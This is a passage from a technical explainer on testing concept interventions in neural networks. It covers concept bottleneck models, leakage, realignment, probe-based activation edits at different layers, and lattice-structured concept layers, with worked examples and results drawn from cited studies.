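The table shows what counts as evidence for a name, which interventions do not. But it still depends on a learned measure of similarity, and a wall and a head of hair might count as similar for reasons that no viewer would guess from the prototypes. A tester should therefore also check which parts of new images the model matches to each prototype, and run the usual interventions on the model's head.

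### Combinations that no training image has

The 112 attributes in CUB allow 2¹¹² combinations, but class-level labels contain at most 200 of them. Changing a single value usually produces a combination absent from the head's training data, and the head's output for it can be arbitrary.

Suppose the training set contains only species A and D from the earlier table, so that birds have either both properties or neither. A head could compute D's score minus A's score as

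6 · yellow belly − 2 · hooked bill − 2.

This gives −2 for A and +2 for D, so the head classifies every training image correctly. But when a tester switches on only "hooked bill" in a photograph of A, the difference falls to −4 and the prediction moves further from D, the species with the hooked bill.

The weight is negative, so strictly the direction claim fails for this head. But the data didn't determine this weight, so it would be a mistake to blame the encoder or the concept's name. Such a bird may also never appear when the head is used.

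In this example, editing both concepts together moves the difference from −2 to +2, as it should. A tester can also refit the head several times on resampled data or with different settings. If the effect of a single edit changes sign across the refitted heads while accuracy stays the same, the data are the cause. Replacing one complete, real attribute list with another avoids the problem, but it can't isolate the effect of a single concept.

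### Correlated concepts that stay behind

Even a well-determined head may hardly respond to one correction, because related concept values are still wrong. If a tester corrects "white wing" but not an incorrect "white belly", the belly value still supports the wrong species. Singhi and colleagues found that an ordinary CBM on CUB needed 13 edits per image, each correcting a group of concepts, to get from about 68% accuracy to 90%.

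Their remedy, concept realignment, is a small network between the concept values and the head. It takes the current values, including the user's corrections, and estimates the true values of all the concepts while keeping those corrections fixed. Training simulates sequences of corrections and needs only the concept labels that the CBM already uses.

| Target | Edits without realignment | Edits with realignment |
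|---|---|---|
| CUB, a tenth of the original concept loss | 23 | 11 |
| CUB, 93.9% class accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| AwA2, a tenth of the original concept loss | over 60 | about 16 |
| AwA2, 98% class accuracy | 19 | 12 |

Class-level labels probably account for part of these large gains. On CUB and AwA2, a network can infer the species from the corrected values and predict the remaining concepts from what it learned about that species in training. On CelebA, where each face has its own labels, the area under the concept-loss curve fell only from 1.59 to 1.52, compared with a fall from 4.26 to 1.13 on AwA2. Singhi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to CelebA's fewer and noisier concepts, which is also plausible.

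The stochastic CBMs of Vandenhirtz and colleagues shift the logits of related concepts according to their covariance, which gives a similar effect without a second network. When a user corrects several concepts, the update accounts for the covariance among them, so two closely related corrections don't count twice as evidence about a third concept.

Hoffmann and colleagues add this update step to a finished CBM without changing its other parts, and switching it off restores the original model's predictions. This makes it a useful diagnostic, because a tester can apply the same edit with the update on and off. If the class output changes only with the update on, stale values were preventing the change. If it doesn't change either way, the tester should overwrite the whole group of related concepts before concluding that the head doesn't use them.

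### Missing concepts

No edit can supply a property that isn't on the concept list. Skirzyński and colleagues built such a case with their robots, whose feet are either pointy or flat, with five subtypes of each. One CBM had a single concept for foot shape, and another had a separate concept for each of the six subtypes in the training sample, as if annotators had listed only what they saw. In the test set, 40% of the robots had one of the four unseen subtypes. Every foot concept in the second CBM is false for these robots, so its list doesn't show whether their feet are pointy.

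| Every concept corrected | Familiar feet | Unseen feet |
|---|---|---|
| One foot-shape concept | 93% | 91% |
| Six subtype concepts | 92% | 77% |

With subtype concepts, overall accuracy levelled off at 85.7%, below the 88% of an ordinary network. The head works well whenever the list describes the robot, but a tester who saw only the overall accuracy might suspect the head.

If the remaining errors cluster in one kind of image, the concept list may be the problem. To check, the tester can fit a new classifier to the true concept values, using data that include those images. If the new classifier does no better than the CBM's own head, the concepts don't contain enough information.

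A bypass doesn't necessarily solve this. The embedding model's vectors contained the shape of the unseen feet, since a probe trained on robots with those feet predicted it with at least 99% accuracy. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unseen ones. The vectors encoded the shape in a form that the model's own label predictor had not learned to use.

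Sometimes a weak response is the right result, because the head really does ignore the concept. Skirzyński and colleagues also required the head's weight on "has knees" to be non-negative, although its true value was negative, and the weight ended up at zero. Accuracy without edits rose, because the encoder detects knees only at chance and the concept had been adding noise. But correcting every concept now gained only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. On the training data, an unconstrained head reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for the constrained one, so the concept did carry information that the constrained head didn't use.

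### Edits that erase leaked information

Writing in a concept's true value can lower the model's accuracy if the unedited model relies on leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee x-ray models with just one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. For one concept, the jointly trained model had a root-mean-square error of 0.44, while a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80. Most of the joint model's accuracy must therefore have come from other information in its single concept value. Overwriting that value with the truth would raise the error to at least about 0.80, even if the head used the concept exactly as named.

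Skirzyński and colleagues use a control to recognise such cases. They round each probability the model predicts to 0 or 1 and write it back as if a person had supplied it. The answer to every concept question stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the overwriting itself. The table shows the change for CBMs on the robots they edited.

| Concept list | Model's own answers | True values |
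|---|---|---|
| Complete, true labels | 0.0% | +25.4% |
| Incomplete, true labels | 0.0% | +27.7% |
| Incomplete, labelled by CLIP | −11.3% | −14.7% |
| Written by a language model | −7.8% | −7.8% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2% | −5.2% |

With automated concepts, setting activations to their true values did harm, but setting them to the model's own answers did nearly as much, so the true values weren't the main problem. The pattern also appeared on real photographs, where correcting every concept in a label-free CBM on the 25 CUB species lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

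Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage. That is probably right, but their edits also set each label-free concept score to its 5th or 95th percentile, and such extreme values can lower accuracy on their own. A tester can separate the two effects by repeating the own-answer control with milder values. If accuracy recovers, the extreme values were at least partly responsible for the drop.

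Energy-based CBMs show a similar drop for a different reason. They predict the class from the image until someone edits a concept, and from the concept values afterwards. With the complete concept list, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% when a perfect intervener corrected up to one concept, then rose to 91.0% when it corrected them all. A test that stopped after one edit would have suggested that correcting concepts lowers accuracy.

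### Leakage poisoning

In some models, leaked information remains after the edit and causes errors when the images differ from the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They trained models on clean images, then corrected concepts on images with "salt and pepper" noise, which corrupts scattered pixels but leaves the picture recognizable to a person.

After the tester corrected every concept, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, as expected of a model without a bypass. A concept embedding model was still much less accurate on noisy images after the same corrections. Selecting c⁺ doesn't remove the noise, because the model computes c⁺ from the noisy image. The model's curves on noisy images fell below the reference line, so it did worse than a classifier that knew only the corrected values.

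Whether this is a false failure depends on the claim being tested. A flat curve on noisy images is good evidence against the sole-route claim but poor evidence against the direction claim, because the head may still use every concept correctly on clean images. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can run the usual bypass check on a clean and a noisy copy of the same photograph, writing the same full set of concept values into both.

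MixCEM is designed to keep the bypass only when it helps. Each concept has a fixed vector, the same for every image, plus a correction r(x) computed from the image x. The model multiplies the correction by 1 − H(p̂), where H(p̂) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability p̂. About 92% of the correction remains at p̂ = 0.99, about 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Noisy images tend to make concept predictions less certain, which weakens the correction when it is likely to mislead.

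On noisy images with corrected concepts, MixCEM improved on the ordinary embedding model by up to about 48%, with the largest gain on a version of AwA2 that had only a tenth of its concepts. It mostly stayed near or above the reference line, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are noisy. It didn't always recover its clean-image accuracy. The method relies on the encoder's predictions being uncertain when an image is unusual, so a confident mistake would let most of the misleading correction through.

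### The person or program that supplies the values

All these tests depend on correct values, and real interveners make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a perfect intervener, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that answered questions about each robot's picture. The table gives the CBM's accuracy after editing up to one, up to three or all concepts. Without edits, accuracy was 84.5% with the complete concept list and 77.6% with the incomplete one.

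| Intervener | Complete, one | Complete, three | Complete, all | Incomplete, one | Incomplete, three | Incomplete, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |

The simulated expert helped most when it made a single correction, and further corrections introduced more errors than they removed. The expert and the language model were both right about 80% of the time overall, but the expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect interventions and the language model only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than guessing, and knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers replaced its answers on knees alone with the expert's, accuracy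 with the complete list and up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%.

If the curve rises and then falls, or stays flat on a model that responds to annotated values, a tester should suspect the intervener. Repeating the same edits with annotated values shows whether the head is at fault. Replacing the intervener's answers with annotated values one concept at a time then shows which mistakes matter. Average accuracy is a poor measure of an intervener whose errors fall on the concepts that most need correcting.

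Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied how people use such a model. In two studies with 705 participants, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or told two species of sparrow apart. Some had no help, some saw the model's prediction, some also saw its six concept values, and some could edit those values. For the sparrows, the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoids the problem with CUB's species-level labels.

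| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy, no help | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concept values that participants edited | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concept values that participants edited | 9% | 5% |

People chose their edits well but made few of them, and about a third of those who could edit never did. In the sparrow study, participants were right 88% of the time when they edited at least one value and 79% when they didn't. In the email study, editing made no significant difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helps when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. The sparrow comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because participants chose when to edit, and the more motivated ones may have edited more.

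These percentages describe the participants' final answers, so they are weak evidence about the concept-to-class mapping, but they can help make simulations more realistic. A simulated user could correct each wrong value with probability 0.33 and spoil each correct one with probability 0.05, as in the sparrow study. This user would add more errors than they fixed whenever the encoder got fewer than about 13% of the values wrong. The simulation may be too pessimistic, since some participants may have changed correct values only to see what would happen, but it is closer to real use than a curve that assumes the user finds and fixes every mistake.

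## Editing concepts at different layers of an ordinary network

Most image classifiers have no unit labeled "yellow belly" for a tester to overwrite, so the tester first has to find the concept in the activations of an ordinary layer. The tester can use any layer, but the same edit may seem to have no effect on the network's output at one layer and have a strong effect at another.

### Probing, editing and recomputing

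Laguna and colleagues describe a three-step procedure. The tester chooses a layer j and trains a probe q on images with concept labels to predict the concepts from that layer's activations z_j. For a new image, the tester searches for activations z′ close to z_j from which the probe predicts the desired concept values c′. The remaining layers then compute the class from z′ instead of z_j. The network's weights do not change.

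Matching c′ exactly could take a very large change, so the search minimises a compromise:

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z_j, z′).

Here L_C measures how far the probe's output is from c′, d is the Euclidean distance, and the weight λ sets how much distance the tester will accept for a better match.

These settings affect the result. Larger values of λ made edits more effective, but on synthetic data many edited activations already lay outside the range of natural ones at λ = 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8. Non-linear probes gave more effective edits than linear ones. On the animal photographs in AwA2, with the same network, concepts and images, edits helped when Laguna and colleagues measured closeness by Euclidean distance but slightly lowered the network's AUROC when they measured it by angle. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one,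 so guessing gives 0.5.)

### The smallest edit for a linear probe

With a linear probe, the tester can work out the edit by hand. Suppose the probe's output is w·z + b and the tester wants it to be t. Moving z at right angles to w makes the edit longer without changing the output, so the shortest edit runs along w and has the form z′ = z + aw. Substituting this into w·z′ + b = t gives w·z + a‖w‖² + b = t. Solving for a gives

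z′ = z + ((t − w·z − b)/‖w‖²) w.

The length of this edit is |t − w·z − b|/‖w‖. If a linear head computes the class score u·z from the same layer, the edit changes the score by

u·(z′ − z) = (u·w)(t − w·z − b)/‖w‖².

This formula doesn't include the probe's accuracy. When u and w are perpendicular, u·w is zero and the score doesn't change, even if the probe classifies every image correctly.

This can happen when a layer holds two copies of a concept. Suppose activations z₁ and z₂ both equal 1 for birds with yellow bellies and 0 for other birds, and the goldfinch score is 3z₂, so that u = (0, 3). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 uses only z₁ and makes no mistakes. For a goldfinch, z = (1, 1). Setting the concept to absent (t = 0) gives

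z′ = (1, 1) + ((0 − 1)/1)(1, 0) = (0, 1).

The probe's output is now 0, as intended, but the goldfinch score is still 3. A tester would conclude that the head doesn't use yellow bellies, although they are the only feature it uses.

A probe with w = (½, ½) is just as accurate. Its ‖w‖² is ½, so the same edit gives

z′ = (1, 1) + ((0 − 1)/½)(½, ½) = (0, 0),

and the score falls from 3 to 0. Two perfect probes at the same layer therefore lead to opposite verdicts. Penalising large probe weights favours the better probe here, because (½, ½) is the shortest weight vector that predicts the concept perfectly. The tester can also train a fresh probe on the edited activations. If it can still recover the original labels, the edit has left a copy behind.

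Now suppose that z₂ records a yellow breast instead, and that nearly every bird in the training set has both properties or neither. The probe with w = (½, ½) predicts bellies almost perfectly. By the same arithmetic, editing "yellow belly" with it lowers the score by 3, even though the head doesn't use the belly at all. The penalty that made the probe include both copies of one concept now makes it mix two concepts.

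Besides training images that show one property without the other, the tester then needs an edit that changes one concept while holding the rest. With one probe per row of a matrix W, and with b and t now lists, the smallest such edit is

z′ = z + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(t − Wz − b),

provided the rows are linearly independent. Setting every target except that for "yellow belly" to the probe's current output keeps the other outputs fixed.

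### Results before and after fine-tuning

Laguna and colleagues also retrain networks to respond better to these edits, a method they call fine-tuning for intervenability. They freeze the probe and all layers up to the edit, then train the later layers to predict the class from edited activations, with true values written in for a random half of the concepts each time. The table compares networks before and after this training. The AUROC values were measured without edits, and the last two columns describe the effect of writing in true concept values.

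| Dataset | Concept AUROC, before / after | Class AUROC, before / after | Edits before | Edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all relevant concepts known | 0.716 / 0.716 | 0.686 / 0.695 | Helped | Helped about as much as in a CBM |
| AwA2 | 0.991 / 0.991 | 0.996 / 0.996 | Helped | Helped more than in a CBM |
| CIFAR-10, concept labels from CLIP | 0.713 / 0.713 | 0.879 / 0.873 | Helped | Helped more than before |
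| MIMIC-CXR (chest x-rays) | 0.743 / 0.744 | 0.789 / 0.808 | Did not help | Helped more than in a CBM |

Concept AUROC hardly changes because the training doesn't alter the activations that the probe receives. On the chest x-rays, the concepts were equally readable before and after the training, but editing the activations went from having no useful effect to having a strong one because the later layers used those activations differently.

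Making concepts more readable doesn't have the same effect. Training the whole network to predict both the concepts and the class raised concept AUROC on the synthetic data from 0.716 to 0.784. But in a version of that data where only 30 of the 120 relevant concepts were known, editing these networks helped less than editing the original network.

Fine-tuning for intervenability needs few labels. On the synthetic data, edits still had a large effect when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples. But the results of a test run after fine-tuning apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original. Like other models trained on interventions, the fine-tuned network has already been trained on the kind of edits used in the test.

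The failure on chest x-rays before fine-tuning is the more informative result, and it could have several causes. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the original network may not rely strongly on the chosen concepts. This would be a little surprising, because most of the concepts are particular findings, such as edema and fracture, and the class is whether the x-ray shows any finding. The probe may instead have found a direction that the later layers don't use, as in the example with two copies.

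The edit may also have been at the wrong depth. In the x-ray network, Laguna and colleagues always edit the second of the four fully connected layers that follow the ResNet-18 backbone. In their appendices, they vary λ, the probe, the distance, the order of the concepts and the backbone, but never the layer. Their result therefore applies to one late layer, and edits at other layers might have worked.

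### Which concepts a layer makes readable

Researchers first compared layers by testing where a probe could detect a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained linear probes at successive layers of image classifiers to distinguish example images of a concept from random images. Probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers.

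*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) reports a much sharper rise for "mammal" in VGG-19, an image network trained on specific labels such as "Husky" and "Persian cat". Although "mammal" is a more general concept than "Husky", its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.04 at an early layer. The score rose to about 0.8 near the end of the convolutional layers.

Both results concern readability. Kim and colleagues use a separate method, called TCAV, to measure whether the network uses a concept. For each image in a class, TCAV computes the rate at which the class score changes for a tiny step along the probe's direction. It then reports the share of images for which this rate is positive. For a linear head, the rate is u·w/‖w‖, and multiplying it by the signed length of the smallest edit gives the edit's effect. TCAV therefore tests the same relationship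 as an edit, but only for very small changes. It also ignores how much the class score changes, so a concept can get the maximum TCAV score by raising every image's class score by a negligible amount.

Kim and colleagues found that the effect of layer depth varied by concept. Stripes influenced the zebra class at earlier layers, while a race concept influenced the "ping-pong ball" class more strongly closer to the output. To guard against meaningless probes, they retrain each one, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed to matter for zebras.

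### Editing the same concepts at every layer

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, searched for the best layer to edit in eleven language models. Each model received a hospital discharge summary and had to assign the main diagnosis to one of 17 disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The chapters also served as the concepts, with labels taken from the codes medical coders assigned.

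They found a direction for each chapter with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They averaged the features separately for summaries inside and outside the chapter, took the difference and converted it back into a direction in the model's activations. They added multiples of this direction at each layer, at the last word-piece of the input. They chose the best layer and strength using half of the notes and measured the results on the other half. The table shows six of the models.

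| Model | Best layer | Strength | Gain in probability of correct answer | Gain beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

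In two rows the last column is larger than the one before it, because random directions lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The chapters were about equally readable at all depths, but the effect of editing them depended on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the swing in the model's behaviour was 0.283 in the most effective layers and 0.022 at other layers where the chapters were essentially as readable. In all five models of the Qwen family, the best layer for editing was roughly 60–85% of the way through the network and was never the most readable layer.

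The Gemma models don't fit this pattern, since their best layers were between 2 and 11. The evidence for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' explanation, that edits work best where a model turns its computation into an answer, is therefore much stronger for Qwen. The Gemma results are also harder to interpret because the effects were small and the dictionaries for most of these models failed before the last layers. All six Gemma models did best at strength 100, the largest tested, so a stronger edit might have given a different best layer.

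*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports edits to emotion concepts in three models that take images and text. In Qwen3-VL, an edit a quarter of the way through the network raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 5.62 and lowered that of the other five by an average of 3.95. The effect was about as strong halfway through. In the other two models, edits had the most effect at relative depths of 0.41 and 0.50. In all three models, edits had less effect at the deepest layer tested.

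Editing a concept can have a larger effect at an early layer than at a later one. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) edited the direction that separates numbers by digit count. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edit raised the model's confidence in telling numbers apart by 0.621 at layer 5, lowered it by 0.242 at layer 8, and changed it by only 0.018 at layer 16, where the categories were most distinct. But in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), which studied how earlier sentences affect a model's choice of sentence structure, edits had little effect at layer 10 and clear effects at layer 15.

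It seems plausible that an edit works in the layers after the network has computed a concept and before it has finished using it. Those layers differ between concepts and models, and these results don't support a general rule that early or late edits work best. Methods designed to locate information don't reliably find the right layers either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the layers that seemed to hold a fact strongly predicted the best layers for editing it in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in another (0.33).

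### How later layers undo an early edit

Many networks have skip connections, which add the output of each block to its input:

z_{j+1} = z_j + F_j(z_j).

If the tester adds an edit δ to z_j, the next layer's activations change by

δ + F_j(z_j + δ) − F_j(z_j).

The skip connection carries δ forward unchanged, but the block's own output may also change. When that change points against δ, it cancels part of the edit.

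Suppose a layer stores 1 for "yellow belly", and the tester overwrites it with 0 without changing the activations that record patches of colour. Suppose also that each later block recomputes the concept from those activations and moves the stored value halfway towards the result, which is still 1. The stored value then rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three blocks, so only an eighth of the edit is left.

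*From Edges to Depth* (2026) measured this kind of decay in a vision transformer, an image network whose blocks have skip connections. The study edited the network's representation of distance from the camera and measured how much of the edit remained readable in later layers. After an edit at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After an edit at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. The study concludes that later blocks partly recompute distance from the rest of the activations. It also describes the early directions as fragile correlations, which suggests that the effect of the layer 1 edit may also have faded quickly because the probe found something that only correlates with distance, leaving less of the concept to edit.

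An edit can also fade even if later layers don't recompute the concept. If a later layer averages four copies of a concept, changing one copy moves the average by only a quarter of the edit. Activations also often grow as successive blocks add their outputs. An edit of length 1 is a tenth the length of activations of length 10, but only a fortieth once they reach length 40, and layers that rescale their input to a standard length shrink the edit in proportion. Later blocks can also amplify or rotate an edit, as *Neural FOXP2* (2026) warns, so a strong effect on the output may be partly due to those changes.

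A tester can follow the edit by placing probes for the same concept at every later layer. If the probe outputs return to the original value, the network has undone the edit, and the unchanged class is weak evidence about whether the network uses the concept. If the outputs stay at the new value and the class still doesn't change, the network probably isn't using the concept, at least in the directions that the probes found.

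In the first case, the tester can repeat the edit at each of the next few layers so that the concept stays at its new value. If the class now changes, compensation was hiding the effect. Repeated edits disturb the network more than a single edit does, so the control should repeat random edits at the same layers. The tester should also stop well before the output, where a different problem arises.

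### When a late edit only moves the class

Near the output, a network's activations may contain little except evidence for each class. A probe can still predict concepts from them, because the class determines most concepts. This is especially likely when concepts are labeled per class.

Take the four species from the earlier example of class codes, where C and D have yellow bellies and A and B do not. Suppose a late layer has one activation per species, in the order A, B, C, D, and the class is whichever is largest. A probe with w = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and b = 0 gives a positive output for the yellow-bellied species and a negative one for the others. For a photograph of A with z = (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0), its output is −0.6. Raising it to 1 takes an edit of (1.6/4)w = 0.4w, so

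z′ = (0.4, −0.4, 0.6, 0.4).

The prediction changes from A to C, which has a yellow belly. This layer contains nothing about bellies, but the result makes the network appear to use the concept as named. The edit raised the scores of two species and lowered those of the other two. Random directions would have a less orderly effect, so the edit would pass that control as well.

The clinical study is open to this objection because its concepts are the answers that the models had to give. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the simplest version of it, that the edits only raise the score of the letter assigned to an answer. For each letter, the model's output weights define a direction that directly raises its score. The chapter directions were almost perpendicular to these letter directions, and editing along them instead didn't reproduce the gain. These results rule out the simplest version,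 but the edits may still have strengthened an internal decision about the chapter that the model had yet to turn into a letter.

With an image classifier, a tester can run the probe on birds that differ from the norm for their species, such as a female without the male's yellow belly. This requires labels for individual images. If the probe gives the same result for these birds as for the rest of their species, it is probably detecting the species rather than the belly color.

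It also helps to know at which layer the class first becomes available. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies a network's final class head to the activations of each earlier layer and records the first layer at which the correct class scores highest. Edits before that layer are less likely to act on a decision the network has already made. However, the head may miss class information that an earlier layer stores in another form, so a class probe trained separately for each layer is a stricter check.

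A late edit can fail for the opposite reason, when the network has already used the concept and stored the result elsewhere. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), which edits weights rather than activations, makes the related point that an edit after a decision has to undo it. The digit-count edit at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct may have been too late.

### Comparing depths fairly

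Edits at early and late layers are comparable only if the tester uses the same concepts, similarly accurate probes, edits of similar size and a random-direction baseline for each layer. The places to edit should match too. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses only the outputs of complete blocks and the output of the first processing stage, which gives 17 places in the image network ResNet-50 and 13 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Dividing each place's position by the total number of places lets a tester compare networks of different depths.

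**Edit size** is the hardest of these to match, because activations have different scales at different layers. Adding a vector of length 30 at every layer changes small activations drastically and large ones only slightly. The emotion study scales its edits to the length of the activations, but warns that even this doesn't give a scale-independent ranking of layers.

Using the same λ everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. If the tester minimises λ(w·z′ + b − t)² + ‖z′ − z‖², a version of the compromise with an exact solution, the edit closes

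λ‖w‖²/(1 + λ‖w‖²)

of the gap between the probe's output and its target. With λ = 0.8, this is 44% when ‖w‖ = 1 but only 17% when ‖w‖ = 0.5. The second layer would seem less responsive simply because its probe has smaller weights. A better choice is to move each image from the typical probe output for "absent" to the typical output for "present", and to report the edit's length relative to that of the activations. If the ranking of layers changes when the tester matches relative lengths instead, the data don't support a claim about depth.

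Probe accuracy can be misleading at early layers of image networks, which have many activations. With standard input images, the first group of blocks in ResNet-50 outputs 56 × 56 × 256 values, or about 800,000, compared with about 100,000 for the last. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labels on a few hundred training images, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on held-out images. Averaging over image positions reduces the number of inputs but discards the belly's location.

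The tester should then compare layers only on concepts that the probes can predict at every layer. Otherwise, the early edits might involve colours and the late ones "mammal", and any difference in the results could come from the concepts rather than the depth. If a probe can't predict a concept at an early layer, editing that concept there isn't meaningful, so its result should be left off the curve, not plotted as zero.

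Random directions are a weaker control in wide layers. In a layer with d activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with the direction that matters for a class, or about 0.06 with 256 activations and 0.02 with 2,048. A concept edit can therefore beat the random baseline by more at a later, wider layer even if the edit has no larger effect there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add stricter controls, including directions for the wrong chapter and those found after shuffling the labels. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models compute jealousy, uses "Weekday" as a placebo concept. Editing it had little effect, while edits to the relevant concepts tended to work best in middle-to-late layers.

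Finally, choosing the best layer after seeing all the results exaggerates the effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) chooses where to edit based on what can be read from the activations, before measuring any edits. That rule prevents cherry-picking, but in the Qwen models it would have missed the most effective layer every time. Where computing time allows, the tester should edit every layer and report all the results alongside the random baseline and the probe's accuracy.

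## Networks with concept layers at several depths

To edit concepts in an ordinary network, a tester must first find them in each layer. Some researchers instead train a network with named concepts at several depths, so that a tester can overwrite concept values at each of these layers. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) built one such model, FoCA-CBM, in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*. An earlier layer predicts widely shared concepts such as "animal", and the last layer adds specific ones such as "long red legs". They report that, on misclassified images, editing a layer chosen to suit the error corrects more predictions than always editing the last layer.

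The two layers differ in depth, in their concepts and in how they connect to the class scores. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it doesn't show that general concepts are best edited early.

### Ordering concepts from general to specific

The ordering comes from Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory that turns a table of classes and their concepts into a hierarchy. Each node in the hierarchy pairs a set of classes with a set of concepts. The set of concepts contains every concept the classes share, and the set of classes contains every class that has all of those concepts. The standard term for such a pair is "formal concept", but "node" is less confusing here.

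Suppose a dog has the concepts "animal", "domesticated" and "barks", a cat has "animal", "domesticated" and "feline", and a tiger has "animal", "feline" and "striped". The hierarchy has three levels above an empty node at the bottom.

| Level, from the bottom | Nodes | All concepts at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {dog, cat, tiger}: animal | animal |
| 2 | {dog, cat}: animal, domesticated; {cat, tiger}: animal, feline | animal, domesticated, feline |
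| 1 | {dog}, {cat} and {tiger}, each with its full list | all five |

A node is more general than another if it has all of the other's classes and at least one more. Moving up to a more general node adds classes and removes concepts. This ordering of nodes is called a lattice.

Each concept layer of FoCA-CBM predicts all the concepts at one level of the lattice. A concept that appears at one level also appears at every level below it, as in the last column. The last concept layer therefore contains the general concepts as well as the specific ones, and "animal" has a value in both layers.

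"General" here means only that many classes share the concept. AwA2 comes with its own concept table, but for ImageNet100 and CIFAR-100, Vemuri and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 700 concepts each, and some of these describe surroundings. The list for "white stork" contains "a tree" and "a sky" as well as "an animal". The list for "electric ray", a fish, contains "mammal", so a tester who sets that concept to its annotated value will mark the fish as a mammal.

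The lattice for AwA2 has 64,315 nodes on 26 levels and took about 37 seconds to compute. The ImageNet100 lattice has 1,593 nodes on 10 levels and took less than 5 seconds.

### Matching levels to network blocks

Vemuri and colleagues decide where in the network each level belongs by measuring how well each block of the backbone separates the classes. They use k-means to sort a block's activations for the training images into as many clusters as there are classes, then count the distinct classes in each cluster. The average count is the block's class-cluster density.

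If the three classes are dogs, cats and tigers, one cluster might contain dogs and cats, another all three classes, and the third only tigers. The density is then (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. In the lattice above, the nodes at level 2 also contain two classes on average, so this block is a natural place for that level's concepts. The stated rule assigns each level to the earliest block whose density is no higher than the level's average number of classes.

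The rule is hard to apply at the bottom of the lattice, where every node contains one class, because a block would need perfectly separated classes to reach a density of 1. The published algorithm avoids this problem by pairing the last block with the most specific level and working backwards.

The ResNet backbones have four blocks, and the models in the main results have two concept layers. In the most accurate ImageNet100 version, the layer for general concepts (from level 5) follows the third block and the layer for specific concepts (from level 1) follows the fourth, so even the earlier concept layer is late in the network.

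Moving it to the second block lowered class accuracy only from 91.92% to 90.69%, but the early class head's accuracy fell from 96.26% to 79.56%. The general concepts were evidently harder to use at that depth.

### How the early layer affects the class

At each chosen block j, a concept encoder g_j reads the backbone's activations z_j, averaged over image positions. A class head f_j then gives every class a score:

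s_j = f_j(g_j(z_j)).

Training pushes the early scores at each level towards all the classes that share a node with the true class at that level. At level 2 of the example, these are the dog, the cat and the tiger for an image of a cat. The last head has to pick out the single correct class.

Each later score is multiplied by a gate, which is the sigmoid of the same class's score at the previous concept layer:

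ŝ_j = s_j · σ(s_{j−1}).

The gate lies between 0 and 1, so a class with a low early score loses most of a positive later score. (The formula in the text uses the previous layer's raw score, whereas the algorithm uses its already gated score. With two concept layers these are the same, because nothing gates the first.)

In this algorithm, every concept encoder takes its input from the backbone, not from an earlier layer's concept values. Overwriting "animal" in the early layer therefore leaves the backbone's activations and the last layer's own value for "animal" unchanged. The edit changes the early class scores, which affect the output only through the multiplication.

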